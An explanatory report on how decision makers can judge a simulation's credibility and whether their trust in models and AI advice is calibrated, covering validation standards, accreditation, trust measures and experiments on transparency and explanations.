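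NASA requires teams to report the levels they reached but sets no minimum. A project can therefore comply with the standard and still rely on a poor simulation, if it reports the poor ratings.

### What the decision maker receives

Under the standard, decision makers should receive the best estimate, its uncertainty, the ratings, any warnings and the risks of accepting the result. If the team has no estimate of the uncertainty, it must say so. Each warning must include at least a rough idea of how the problem affects the result. A manager who learns only that a simulation went outside its validated range cannot tell whether this matters.

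For the advice line, a report that met these requirements might read: "The model gives an average wait of 12 minutes. Nobody has checked the model above 28 calls an hour, and this plan uses it at 36. We have varied only one of its six inputs to see how much the result changes. Small errors could have large effects at this volume, so the true wait could be well over 15 minutes." A manager who knows no queueing theory can see from this that the 12-minute estimate is not enough to base a decision on.

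A full report on a large model could run to hundreds of pages, and a busy board may look only at the chart. Printing the warning on the chart itself, as the handbook suggests, also helps because people often copy a chart into a new presentation without the surrounding text. In *Columbia*'s case, the senior managers might have learned of Crater's limits from such a warning.

### Official approval

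The US Department of Defense goes further and has an official decide whether a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, a step called accreditation. Hall and Turner (2025), in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, describe how one Navy office prepares these decisions. Its analysts derive criteria from a detailed statement of the intended use. They then rate the risk of relying on the model in ten areas and plan only the tests that would reduce that risk. Hall and Turner describe the process as cost-effective, but they work for a contractor that supports the office, so their judgement is not independent.

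If the remaining risk is low, the analysts recommend full accreditation. Otherwise, they may recommend accreditation with limitations, accreditation after changes to the model, or no accreditation. The official can then accept the risk or pay for more work.

Accreditation gives a busy decision maker a clearer answer than a set of ratings does, and it makes someone accountable for that answer. But the answer is also easier to shorten. People may repeat "accredited with limitations" as "accredited", and someone may then use the model for a purpose that the accrediting official never considered. Anyone told that a model is accredited should ask which uses the accreditation covers.

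British civil servants work from guidance instead. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) covers quality assurance for all kinds of government analysis and is meant for people who commission and use analysis as well as those who produce it. The original followed Sir Nicholas Macpherson's review of modelling in government, and the new edition is the first update in ten years, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). In a draft of the new edition, the Government Analysis Function explains that the book covers what to do but not how. The draft also quotes the UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010, Analysis*, under which the book's detailed guidance "should be followed". The standard uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A minister who hears that a model follows the AQuA Book therefore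 still needs to ask what its analysts checked.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Hall and Turner argue that a simulation needs accuracy, capability and usability to be credible. Capability means that it represents everything that affects the problem in enough detail. Usability covers the documentation, support and management that keep people from misusing it. They base this on experience and on conversations with people who use simulations to make decisions, not on an experiment.

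Capability is in principle part of accuracy, since a model that leaves out something important for a particular use will give wrong answers for that use. It still helps to check capability separately, because people can only measure accuracy where they have data. The advice line's model was accurate everywhere the modeller had looked, but asking whether it included everything the nurses do would have exposed the problem without any new measurements. Usability is more clearly separate from accuracy, because an accurate program with an out-of-date manual can still mislead the people who run it.

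Hall and Turner also show that comparing only the final result can mislead. In one test, a simulated missile and a real one took very different paths, although both headed for the target and missed, the simulated one by half as much. The analysts couldn't tell from the miss distances why the paths differed, so they compared separate parts of the model with the test data. Between two and five seconds into the flight, the real missile's sensors had recorded implausible noise, perhaps because of vibration, and the analysts found the simulation more believable. When they fed the measured guidance commands into the model, the simulated missile still flew too low, which pointed to an error in thrust or drag.

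A mismatch between a simulation and a measurement can come from a fault in either one, and a match can come from two errors that cancel out. But modellers need independent grounds for rejecting a measurement, such as a known problem with the sensor. Otherwise, they could dismiss any data that contradicted their model.

### Models for exploring possibilities

Some simulations are not meant to predict anything. For example, health officials might simulate a disease that does not yet exist, under thousands of different assumptions about how it spreads, to find out which vaccination plans fail most often. They cannot check the results against a real outbreak because none has happened.

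Yilmaz and Liu argue that accuracy is only part of what makes such a model credible, and that it may not apply where there are no data. They would also consider whether the model suits its purpose, whether its explanations fit what people already know about the subject, and whether it leads to useful lines of inquiry. They point out that modellers must trade off generality, precision and accuracy, so no model can suit every context.

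This is consistent with Hall and Turner's claim that accuracy is necessary, because they ask only for enough accuracy to support the intended use, and different uses need very different amounts. If officials conclude that one vaccination plan beats another under every assumption they tried, the model has to rank the plans correctly but does not have to predict the number of cases. If they order 4,000 hospital beds based on one run, that run's numbers have to be right.

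Judging a model only by whether it helps people ask questions is a poor safeguard, because a wrong model can also raise many interesting questions. Officials can still check that the program does what its designers intended and that the assumptions cover a wide enough range. They should also look for anything that all the runs share. If every run assumes that people accept the vaccine as soon as it is available, officials will learn nothing from thousands of runs about what happens when people refuse.

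The record of permitted uses should also rule out treating an exploratory result as a forecast. Otherwise, the death toll from a scenario that modellers included as an extreme case can appear in a newspaper or a budget as the model's prediction.

### When nobody can observe the future

To test the method behind a long-range projection, modellers could give a hospital model only the records up to 2004, run it to 2019 and compare the result with what happened. For a fair test, the assumptions have to reflect what people expected in 2004, because modellers who know the outcome can easily choose assumptions that lead to it. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of change that happened in those 15 years. A model that predicted the effects of an ageing population very well could still be wrong about the effects of a new drug.

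Modellers can also test parts of a model separately. For example, a projection of bed numbers depends on how long patients stay after a hip operation, which hospitals can measure now. Similar systems may provide further evidence. If another region has already moved much of its care out of hospital, its records could show how many beds this saved, provided its patients and services are not too different.

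Another option is to compare the model with one people already have reason to trust. Hall and Turner's team checked a model of how the atmosphere absorbs infrared light against an industry standard and got similar results, with some differences that experts had to explain. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same assumption or data, because they may share an error.

Experts can also judge whether the results look plausible. Hall and Turner advise giving them any available test data, comparisons with other models and an extensive sensitivity analysis, and keeping the panel to fewer than eight or ten active members. The experts should stick to criteria agreed in advance, or they may spend the meeting explaining how they would have built the model. Their main weakness is that they compare results with what they expect, so they may reject a correct result that surprises them,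 as the manager of the walk-in clinic did, or approve a wrong one that confirms a common belief.

If a decision can be carried out in stages, the real system can provide the missing evidence. The advice line could first take on some of its neighbour's calls, bringing the total to 32 an hour. The simulation would predict an average wait of 4.5 minutes, but the real average would be 6.6. That two-minute gap is too large to count as a match, so the manager would discover the problem before waits became dangerous. If the figures had agreed, the modeller could have extended the validated range to 32 calls an hour, as NASA's handbook allows when new data confirm a prediction. Staging is harder with a building, but a hospital could open one wing first or leave room for another.

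### Questions a decision maker can ask

Decision makers do not need to understand the equations to find out whether someone has done this work. The table lists questions they can ask the modeller.

| Question | A poor answer |
|---|---|
| What decision is this model suitable for? | "It's a general-purpose model." |
| What is the most extreme case you have checked against reality, and does our plan go beyond it? | "It's fully validated." |
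| Where do the data come from, and what do they leave out? | "They're the official figures." |
| Which assumption would change the answer if it were slightly wrong? | "All our assumptions are conservative." |
| How far off could the result be? | "We ran it a thousand times." |
| Who outside your team has checked it, and what did they criticise? | "Everyone was very happy with it." |
| What should we not use it for? | "I can't think of anything." |
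| What would be the first sign that it was wrong? | "We'll know when the hospital opens." |

Most of these poor answers could be true, but they give the decision maker nothing to check. A good answer to the second question would be "28 calls an hour, and your plan needs 36." "We don't know" can also be a good answer if the modeller can explain what it would take to find out.

Good answers do not guarantee a good model, so the decision maker should ask to see the evidence for at least one answer, preferably the one the decision depends on most. For the advice line, that evidence would be the list of everything the model assumes a nurse does during a call. Any of the four nurses could have spotted what was missing from it.

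## How to measure whether trust matches what the simulation deserves

Once a team has recorded what a simulation is fit for, it can check whether users' beliefs match that record. Researchers usually ask people how much they trust a tool or watch whether they follow its output. Both methods can mislead unless the researchers also know how good the tool is.

### Asking people how much they trust a tool

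Many trust questionnaires build on one from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). The team based it on what people mean by "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires were based on researchers' theories. They had 120 people rate how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, then had 30 people compare the most relevant words in pairs. The team grouped the words that people found similar and turned the groups into 12 statements. For example, the group that included "lie" and "phony" became "The system is deceptive".

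Participants in this work rated words and did not use a machine, so the work could not show whether people with high scores go on to rely on a tool. Some of the statements also fit simulations badly. A bed model has no intentions, so a board member who calls it deceptive probably suspects the modeller. It would be better to ask about the model and the modeller separately.

Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost exact opposites: their ratings correlated at about −0.95, which would justify a single score. However, Sheridan cites later work by Lyons and colleagues suggesting that the two may be independent. If so, a middling score could come from someone with no strong view or from someone who both trusts and distrusts the tool, and an evaluator would have to check the answers to individual statements to tell which.

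It is also unclear what trust score people should have. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to set cut-offs for a nine-item scale by surveying 938 people about facial recognition for policing and for payments. They matched scores to phrases such as "I mostly trust it", and argued that people who trust a system completely may be over-trusting it. The warning is useful, but the cut-offs only link people's scores to their own descriptions of their trust. Participants had watched a short video about each system, and the survey did not measure how well the systems worked.

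The right trust score also depends on what the simulation is used for. The advice line's simulation, for example, deserves far more trust at 28 calls an hour than at 36. Yet much research measures trust with one overall rating, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out.

An easier alternative, which needs no past decisions or known outcomes, is to ask the line's manager which of ten possible uses the simulation is fit for. Someone can then compare the answers with the modeller's record of permitted uses. If the record is sound, accepting a use it excludes indicates over-trust, and rejecting a use it permits indicates distrust.

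### Why a rise in trust may not be an improvement

Suppose a hospital's workshop on its bed model raises the average trust score from 4.0 to 5.5 out of 7. If the model is faulty, the workshop has made things worse. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) argues that such a rise is meaningless unless the researchers know how trustworthy the tool is. They should therefore test people with tools of different quality. The invented scores below show why.

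| | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Before either workshop | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After workshop X | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| After workshop Y | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Workshop X makes people trust any model, while workshop Y helps them tell a sound model from a faulty one. The workshops would look equally good to anyone who tested people's trust with only the sound model.

Miller also recommends measuring reliance as well as reported trust, in tasks where people have something to lose. In one design, participants first use two tools, one of which researchers have secretly made worse, for example by adding random errors. For each new task, they then choose which tool to rely on before seeing either answer. If they pick the better tool about half the time, they have not learned to tell the two apart.

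A questionnaire cannot replace such a test, because the link between trust and reliance varies widely in strength (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana et al., 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which giving people information about an expert system brought their confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

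### Two directors who follow the same number of recommendations

Over-reliance can be defined as the share of a tool's wrong outputs that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. Ideally, both would be zero.

Suppose a simulation advises a hospital each week on whether to open its spare ward. Over 100 weeks, 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. There are only two options, so a director who rejects a wrong recommendation takes the right action. Director A follows 76 of the right recommendations and 6 of the wrong ones. Director B also follows 82 recommendations but picks them at random.

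| | Director A | Director B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 65.6 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 6 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 82% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 18% |
| Right actions | 90 | about 69 |

Director B follows the simulation about as often as it is right, which could pass for good calibration. Yet a director who followed every recommendation without reading it would act rightly 80 times, well ahead of Director B. If a tool is right a fraction *p* of the time, and someone follows a fraction *r* of its outputs at random, then

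share of right actions = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

With *p* at 0.8, following ten more recommendations at random adds six right actions on average. People who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones should therefore follow all of them, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Overruling the tool helps only when the rejected recommendations are more likely to be wrong than right. Directors A and B each rejected 18 recommendations, of which 14 were wrong in A's case and about 4 in B's.

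The overall rate of reliance therefore cannot show whether someone is using a simulation well. But most planning decisions are more complicated than this example, because a board that rightly rejects an estimate of 540 beds still has to choose another number, which may be worse.

### Sheridan's three quantitative models

In *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) adapted three established models from signal detection, the calibration of estimates and control engineering so that researchers could measure trust numerically.

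Signal detection theory deals with yes-or-no judgements made on uncertain evidence. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* explains that each judgement is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. For the two directors, the signal to detect is a wrong recommendation. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a hit, following one is a miss, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. The miss rate therefore measures over-reliance, and the false alarm rate measures under-reliance.

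The theory assumes that every recommendation looks suspicious to some degree, and that wrong ones look more suspicious on average. The two kinds form overlapping bell curves, and the director rejects anything above a certain threshold of suspicion. The distance between the peaks of the curves, called *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the director can tell right from wrong:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

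Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Director A has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so *d*′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. Director B rejects 18% of both kinds, so *d*′ is zero.

Someone can become more cautious without getting any better at spotting errors. If Director A lowered the threshold enough to catch 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, with the same *d*′, they would also reject about 15 of the 80 right ones. Right actions would fall from 90 to 83. This would still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, for example by leaving patients without beds. A campaign telling managers to "be more sceptical" probably moves the threshold, but to improve *d*′ they need to learn what a wrong result looks like.

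An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why researchers should measure people's readiness to agree with a tool separately from their ability to spot its errors. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest of four displays to 66.9% with the most detailed. With the most detailed display, people followed more of the right advice (77% instead of 68%) but also more of the wrong advice (65% instead of 56%), although the second change could be due to chance. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by *d*′, was about 0.3 with the plainest display and 0.4 with the most detailed. Mishra and colleagues concluded that people had mostly become readier to agree with the AI, not better at spotting its errors.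 Even with the most detailed display, people made fewer correct decisions than they would have by always following the AI's advice.

Researchers can apply Sheridan's second model, the calibration of estimates, by comparing how reliable a person thinks a tool is with its actual reliability. A director who thinks 95 of the simulation's 100 recommendations are right, when 80 are, over-trusts it by 15 percentage points. The director's estimate is in the same units as the tool's track record, unlike a score out of 7.

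A decision maker can be right about a simulation's overall accuracy and still misjudge it under particular conditions. Suppose the simulation is right in 76 of 80 ordinary weeks but only 4 of 20 holiday weeks. A director who expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little in ordinary weeks and too much in holiday weeks. The director's trust lacks what Lee and See called specificity, which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between contexts. A director who knew the difference could follow the simulation in ordinary weeks, overrule it in holiday weeks, and make the right decision in 92 of the 100 weeks without knowing how the simulation works.

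The third model comes from controllers that use an internal model to predict the process they control. A gap between prediction and measurement shows that the internal model is wrong. Users also have a mental model of their tools, and asking them to predict an output tests it. For example, a director could predict how many beds the simulation will add if admissions rise by 5%, and then run it. Directors who predict well know how the simulation behaves, so they may notice when it does something odd. But they could predict a faulty simulation just as well, so their success would not show that it deserves trust.

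### The truck-dispatch experiment

People can recognise that a tool is poor and still do worse when they use it. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 people online to send delivery trucks to the regions where they would earn the most. For each of four maps, a different software aid proposed a plan, which participants could correct. The plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible result, and participants had the data to find the faults.

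Participants trusted the perfect aid more than the 40% aid, and they tended to rank the more accurate of the four aids higher. Yet their final plans were significantly worse with any of the three imperfect aids than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the proposed plan, starting from it and not changing it enough.

Lower trust in the poor aids was not enough to bring participants' plans up to the standard they reached with the perfect aid. With the perfect aid, they only had to leave the plan alone. To improve a poor aid's plan, they had to find which trucks were in the wrong place, and they could not have worked that out from a general feeling that the aid was poor. The experiment does not prove that the poor aids did harm, because no group planned routes without an aid and participants might have done just as badly on their own.

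The accuracy of the aid explained only 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in participants' trust on any one map, so Frame and colleagues are too generous in saying that participants successfully calibrated their trust. Trust also fell after the first map regardless of the aid's quality. Participants who said they knew a lot about algorithms trusted the aids more and made worse plans, so self-rated expertise is a poor substitute for a test.

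A hospital should score the final decision as well as the trust rating. A board that calls a model unreliable and then moves its own estimate from 540 beds to 550 may have relied on the model heavily.

### Recording what people think first

People can agree with a tool without relying on it. If a director already planned to open the spare ward and the simulation recommends the same, nobody can tell whether the simulation made any difference. Researchers therefore often record a person's answer before showing the tool's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this two-step method.

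A decision maker's first answer, given before she sees the simulation's recommendation, also shows where a mistake came from. Suppose Director A's first answer was already wrong in four of the six weeks when she followed a wrong recommendation. She then switched from a right choice to a wrong one in only two weeks. More scepticism about the simulation might help her avoid those switches, but the other four weeks suggest that she misjudges demand herself.

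Some researchers count only the cases in which the tool changed a right answer to a wrong one, so readers have to check what a published rate means. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that AI misled teams in a question-answering game on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started with the right answer. The AI may have been right too on many of the occasions when teams started out right, so this figure cannot be compared with Director A's 30%, which is a share of wrong recommendations only.

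For a numerical result such as a bed count, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a director first estimates 600 beds, sees a simulated result of 540 and settles on 560, the weight is −40/−60, or 0.67. A weight of 0 would mean the director ignored the simulation, and a weight of 1 would mean the director adopted its result.

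The right weight depends on how accurate each source is. If the director's estimates are typically wrong by 60 beds and the simulation's by 30, and their errors are independent with no tendency to be too high or too low, the best weight for the simulation is

60² / (60² + 30²) = 0.8

That gives 552 beds, so the director gave the simulation slightly too little weight. The calculation would change if both estimates came from the same faulty admissions records, because their errors would no longer be independent.

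### When decisions are rare and outcomes unknown

These measures work best when there are many decisions with known outcomes, but a board may choose a hospital's size only once. The research is also a poor guide to how experienced planners behave, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. An organisation can still collect evidence about its own decision makers.

One way to measure whether trust is warranted is to plant known errors in practice briefings. A modeller could prepare 20 briefings about past weeks, ten from the working simulation and ten from versions with a deliberate fault, such as an outdated length of stay or a week far outside the validated range. Some faults should be subtle, because people spot glaring ones most easily. For each briefing, the director decides whether to act on the result, overrule it or send it back for checks, which is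 often the best response to a doubtful simulation. However, a director who sends back all 20 briefings catches every fault without distinguishing good results from bad.

The organisers should tell participants that some briefings contain faults, and make sure nobody uses those briefings for a real decision. The warning will probably make people more watchful than usual, so they may catch more faults in the exercise than they would in their ordinary work. With only ten faults, the results are also imprecise. If a director catches seven, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The exercise can identify someone who catches nothing, but it cannot reliably rank two directors who catch six and eight.

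For a real decision, the modeller can ask each board member to write down a forecast before anyone sees the simulated result. Each forecast should include a range and state what result would change the member's mind. Members then cannot claim that they expected the result all along, and the modeller can calculate each member's weight of advice. But people may cling to a number they have written down, which could reduce their reliance on the simulation. Keeping the forecasts private might make it easier for members to revise them.

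The organisation should also log when people followed the simulation and when they overruled it, including what they did instead and why. Without both kinds of decision, nobody can calculate either error rate. The log should include results that required no action, which are easy to forget. A director who leaves the spare ward closed because the simulation showed no shortage has relied on it just as much as one who opens the ward because it showed one. Research on alarms, including *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), measures how people respond to an alarm separately from how they respond to a signal that all is well.

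Years later, someone can compare the log with what happened, preferably using outcomes that the decision did not affect. Opening more beds changes how full a hospital is, but probably not how many people break a hip, so the forecast of hip fractures is a fairer test of the simulation. The log can be useful much sooner if the overruled results have something in common. If all nine results that a director overruled supported having fewer beds, the director may simply want a bigger hospital.

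## Whether showing how the model works corrects trust

When people trust a simulation too much or too little, modellers often show them how it works, hoping they will then rely on it only where it is sound. Experiments only partly support this hope, and in some of them, people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its mistakes.

### The case for transparency

The telephone advice line shows how well transparency can work. Its simulation badly underestimates the wait if the line takes on its neighbour's calls, because it leaves out the time nurses spend on notes. Suppose the modeller shows the staff a diagram of all the nurses' tasks included in the simulation. A nurse notices that notes are missing, and the modeller works out that adding them would make a large difference under the new plan but very little at present. The manager then rightly stops trusting the simulation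 for the new plan and continues to trust it for the current rota.

The simulation's track record could not have corrected the manager's trust, because its results had matched the real waits at every call volume the line had handled. Someone who knows a model's structure can reason about conditions that have never occurred, which a track record cannot cover. This is the best argument for transparency, and it matters most for decisions such as how large to build a hospital, where there may be no relevant track record.

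In *Our Ten Years of Work on Transparent Box Business Simulation*, Machuca, Ruiz del Castillo and colleagues made a similar case about business games, in which players run a simulated firm. In most such games, players see only the results of their decisions, so they proceed by trial and error and react to symptoms. Players can also argue without realising that each of them imagines the firm differently. Machuca and colleagues therefore wanted players to be able to consult a diagram of causes and effects, and even the main equations, at any time.

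People can support transparency without claiming that it increases trust in a model. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) quotes Rudin and co-authors, who argue that understandable models can also create distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

Publishing a model can help people who never look at it, because an outside expert may find an error that the modeller then fixes. The fix makes the model more trustworthy, whether or not decision makers trust it more. Experiments on individual users do not test this benefit, so their results are not an argument against publishing code.

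Transparency can correct a user's own trust only if the user looks at the model's structure, understands it, notices what is wrong or missing, works out whether it matters for the result, and changes the decision accordingly. If users completed each of these five steps 70% of the time, only about 17% would complete them all, so transparency could help at every step and still change few decisions.

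### Business simulators with the structure on view

Machuca and colleagues tested their idea on business students in Seville. Twenty-four groups of three used a closed simulator and 36 used an open one, and then each student individually answered questions about how the simulated firm worked. On questions that required following a long chain of causes, users of the open simulator averaged 8.2 out of 10 and users of the closed one averaged 5.7. The gap was much smaller on basic questions, at 9.4 to 8.8.

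Besides the diagrams, the open groups had a special session on the firm's causal structure, and facilitators insisted that players use the diagrams, which Machuca and colleagues say players do not tend to do naturally. The experiment is therefore good evidence for teaching people the structure, but weaker evidence for only showing it on screen.

*Enhancing Learning Capabilities by Providing Transparency in Business Simulators* (Größler, Maier and Milling, 2000) also reports an experiment on structural information and concludes that the subject needs further research. Größler's earlier conference paper, *Structural Transparency as an Element of Business Simulators*, illustrates the difficulties. In that experiment, 34 graduate students ran a simulated company through three scenarios, the last of which threatened it with bankruptcy. One group had a lesson on the company's feedback structure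 and help pages that described it. A second group had the same help pages but an irrelevant lecture, and a control group had the irrelevant lecture and ordinary help pages.

Only the students who had the lesson became significantly better at predicting the effects of decisions, and they significantly outperformed the control group only in the last scenario. The help pages alone made no detectable difference, perhaps because students rarely opened them. Students with only the pages opened them about 13 times on average over 45 rounds of decisions. Students who did well on the knowledge test were not much better at running the company (*r* = 0.15).

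These results are fragile. The groups were small, and students chose their own group, though without knowing how the groups differed. Größler found clearer benefits from the lesson when he merged the two groups that had not had it, but he decided to merge them only after seeing how little students used the help pages.

In a larger experiment, 247 students at a German university ran a simulated developing country for 50 simulated years. Every five years they set spending on education, health and roads, aiming for the highest income per person after interest on the national debt. Beforehand, some students read a text, while others explored the model by moving sliders and watching graphs of the results change immediately. About half of those who explored the model saw the graphs inside a diagram of its causes and effects.

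| Preparation | Students | Median final income per person, after interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a text | 83 | 359 |
| Exploring with graphs only | 79 | 921 |
| Exploring with graphs inside a diagram | 85 | 842 |

Exploring the model first more than doubled the median result. Adding the diagram did not improve the median, and the difference between the groups that explored with and without it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.93). The medians are more informative than the averages because some students bankrupted the country, and their growing debts pulled all three averages below zero.

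The diagram helped slightly more with understanding. The two groups of explorers did not clearly differ on any of eight multiple-choice questions, but those who had seen the diagram included more elements of a good strategy when they wrote advice for the prime minister, even though their own results were no better. The researchers suggest that answering questions about a model and managing it for 50 years require different kinds of knowledge, and that students could look at the diagram without having to think about it.

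These experiments measured understanding or performance, not trust, and their subjects were students using a simulator to learn, whereas a hospital board has to decide whether to believe a forecast. They are still relevant to the board because they show that people may not use information about a model's structure, and that those who do understand it may not make better decisions.

### Clear models and large mistakes

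Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, came closer to measuring trust by recording how far people followed a model's predictions. In four online experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including the dollar value it gave to each bathroom and square foot. Others used the same model without seeing the formula. The model used either two features of each apartment or eight, but the researchers made sure that both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

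The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others had to guess each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula were off by $132,000 on average, while the other groups with a model were off by $206,000 to $261,000. This is a large effect, roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the simple formula helped people understand how the model worked.

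Showing participants how the model worked did not make them follow it more closely. Their estimates of apartment prices differed from the model's by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people who used the eight-feature model without seeing how it worked. Participants would have done better to follow the model, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

To test whether people could catch a large mistake, the researchers included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula had enough information to spot the problem, since a third bathroom in such a small apartment is hardly worth $350,000. Yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see the formula. The test statistics imply a difference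 of about 0.2 standard deviations in this experiment and about 0.35 in the second, which used prices typical of the whole United States.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why showing the formula did harm. The extra detail may have distracted people from the unusual apartment. Participants also had to guess the model's answer before estimating the price themselves, and those who guessed well had just written down a high price, which may have influenced their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did any detectable harm. In the fourth, they did not have to guess the model's answer, and the harm returned. It disappeared again when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw this message moved further from the model's inflated price.

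The participants were members of the public and had only a few unusual apartments to judge, so the experiments do not show that a clear formula usually hides mistakes. An experienced property valuer might have used the formula well. But a short message that explained nothing about the model helped people more than the formula did. Similarly, a hospital board can check the arithmetic in a formula for converting bed-days into beds and still not notice that the bed-days come from a pandemic year. A note saying "these records are from 2020" would be more likely to make the board question the data.

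### What newer studies say about explanations

Most recent experiments study advice from AI rather than from simulations. The explanations they use usually give reasons for a particular answer, much as a modeller might explain why a forecast came out high.

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. This result does not show whether explanations improved calibration, because it does not account for whether the systems deserved the extra trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) has the same limitation. Its participants trusted an AI that reviewed computer code more when it gave full explanations than when it gave none.

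A better test is whether a person and an AI together outperform whichever is better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that measured this. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did about 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, it did about 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes no effect.

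Feedback could help because people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. However, only ten of the 74 studies provided feedback, and none compared people who had it with similar people who did not, so other differences between the studies may explain the apparent benefit. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly. If their interpretation is right, explaining a long-range forecast to a board is less likely to correct its trust, because the board will not see the outcome for years.

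Explanations can also be persuasive without being informative. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately before giving its overall advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, people who could see them followed the advice more often than people who could not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Overall, people who could see them followed more of the right advice (75% instead of 70%) but overruled less of the wrong advice (36% instead of 42%).

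A slide showing that two bed models give similar answers could influence a board in the same way, even if both use the same faulty admissions data.

People's confidence in their own answers can improve in one way while getting worse in another. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which examines explanations written by a language model, reports that people's average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 with the least information to 3.90 with the fullest explanations. But higher confidence went with higher accuracy only when people had the fullest explanations, and even then very weakly.

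Explanations can also lead people to neglect a good tool. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) asked 609 people to act as bread shop managers and order stock each day without knowing how many customers would come. Most could choose between their own order and an algorithm's. The algorithm was worth following, since only 52 participants earned more than it did.

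| What people learned about the algorithm | How often they followed it | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Only general information | 45% | 4.1 |
| Why it works as it does | 47% | 4.2 |
| How it calculates each order | 40% | 3.9 |
| Both why and how | 36% | 4.3 |
| Its running profit beside their own | 48% | 4.8 |

People who learned both why and how followed the algorithm significantly less often than those with only general information. People who learned only how it calculates orders also followed it less often, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Altintas and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that people who understood the calculation thought they could do it better themselves. A planner who learns that a bed model mostly multiplies admissions by lengths of stay might likewise decide that their own spreadsheet is just as good.

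Seeing the algorithm's profit raised people's trust in it, and that trust was justified. But the people who saw the profit did not follow the algorithm significantly more often than those who had only general information. The researchers also recruited this group four months after the others, so it may have differed in other ways.

It may matter whether people use a disclosure to check a result or only to understand it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the AI's explanations said they relied on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. The correlations were fairly small, and people who were already sceptical may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

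### Displaying uncertainty and limits

A modeller can also report a model's confidence without explaining how the model works. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust, while explaining individual predictions had no noticeable effect. But showing confidence alone did not improve the decisions people made with the AI. In another study the paper reviews, people's trust depended much more on the model's stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in each prediction.

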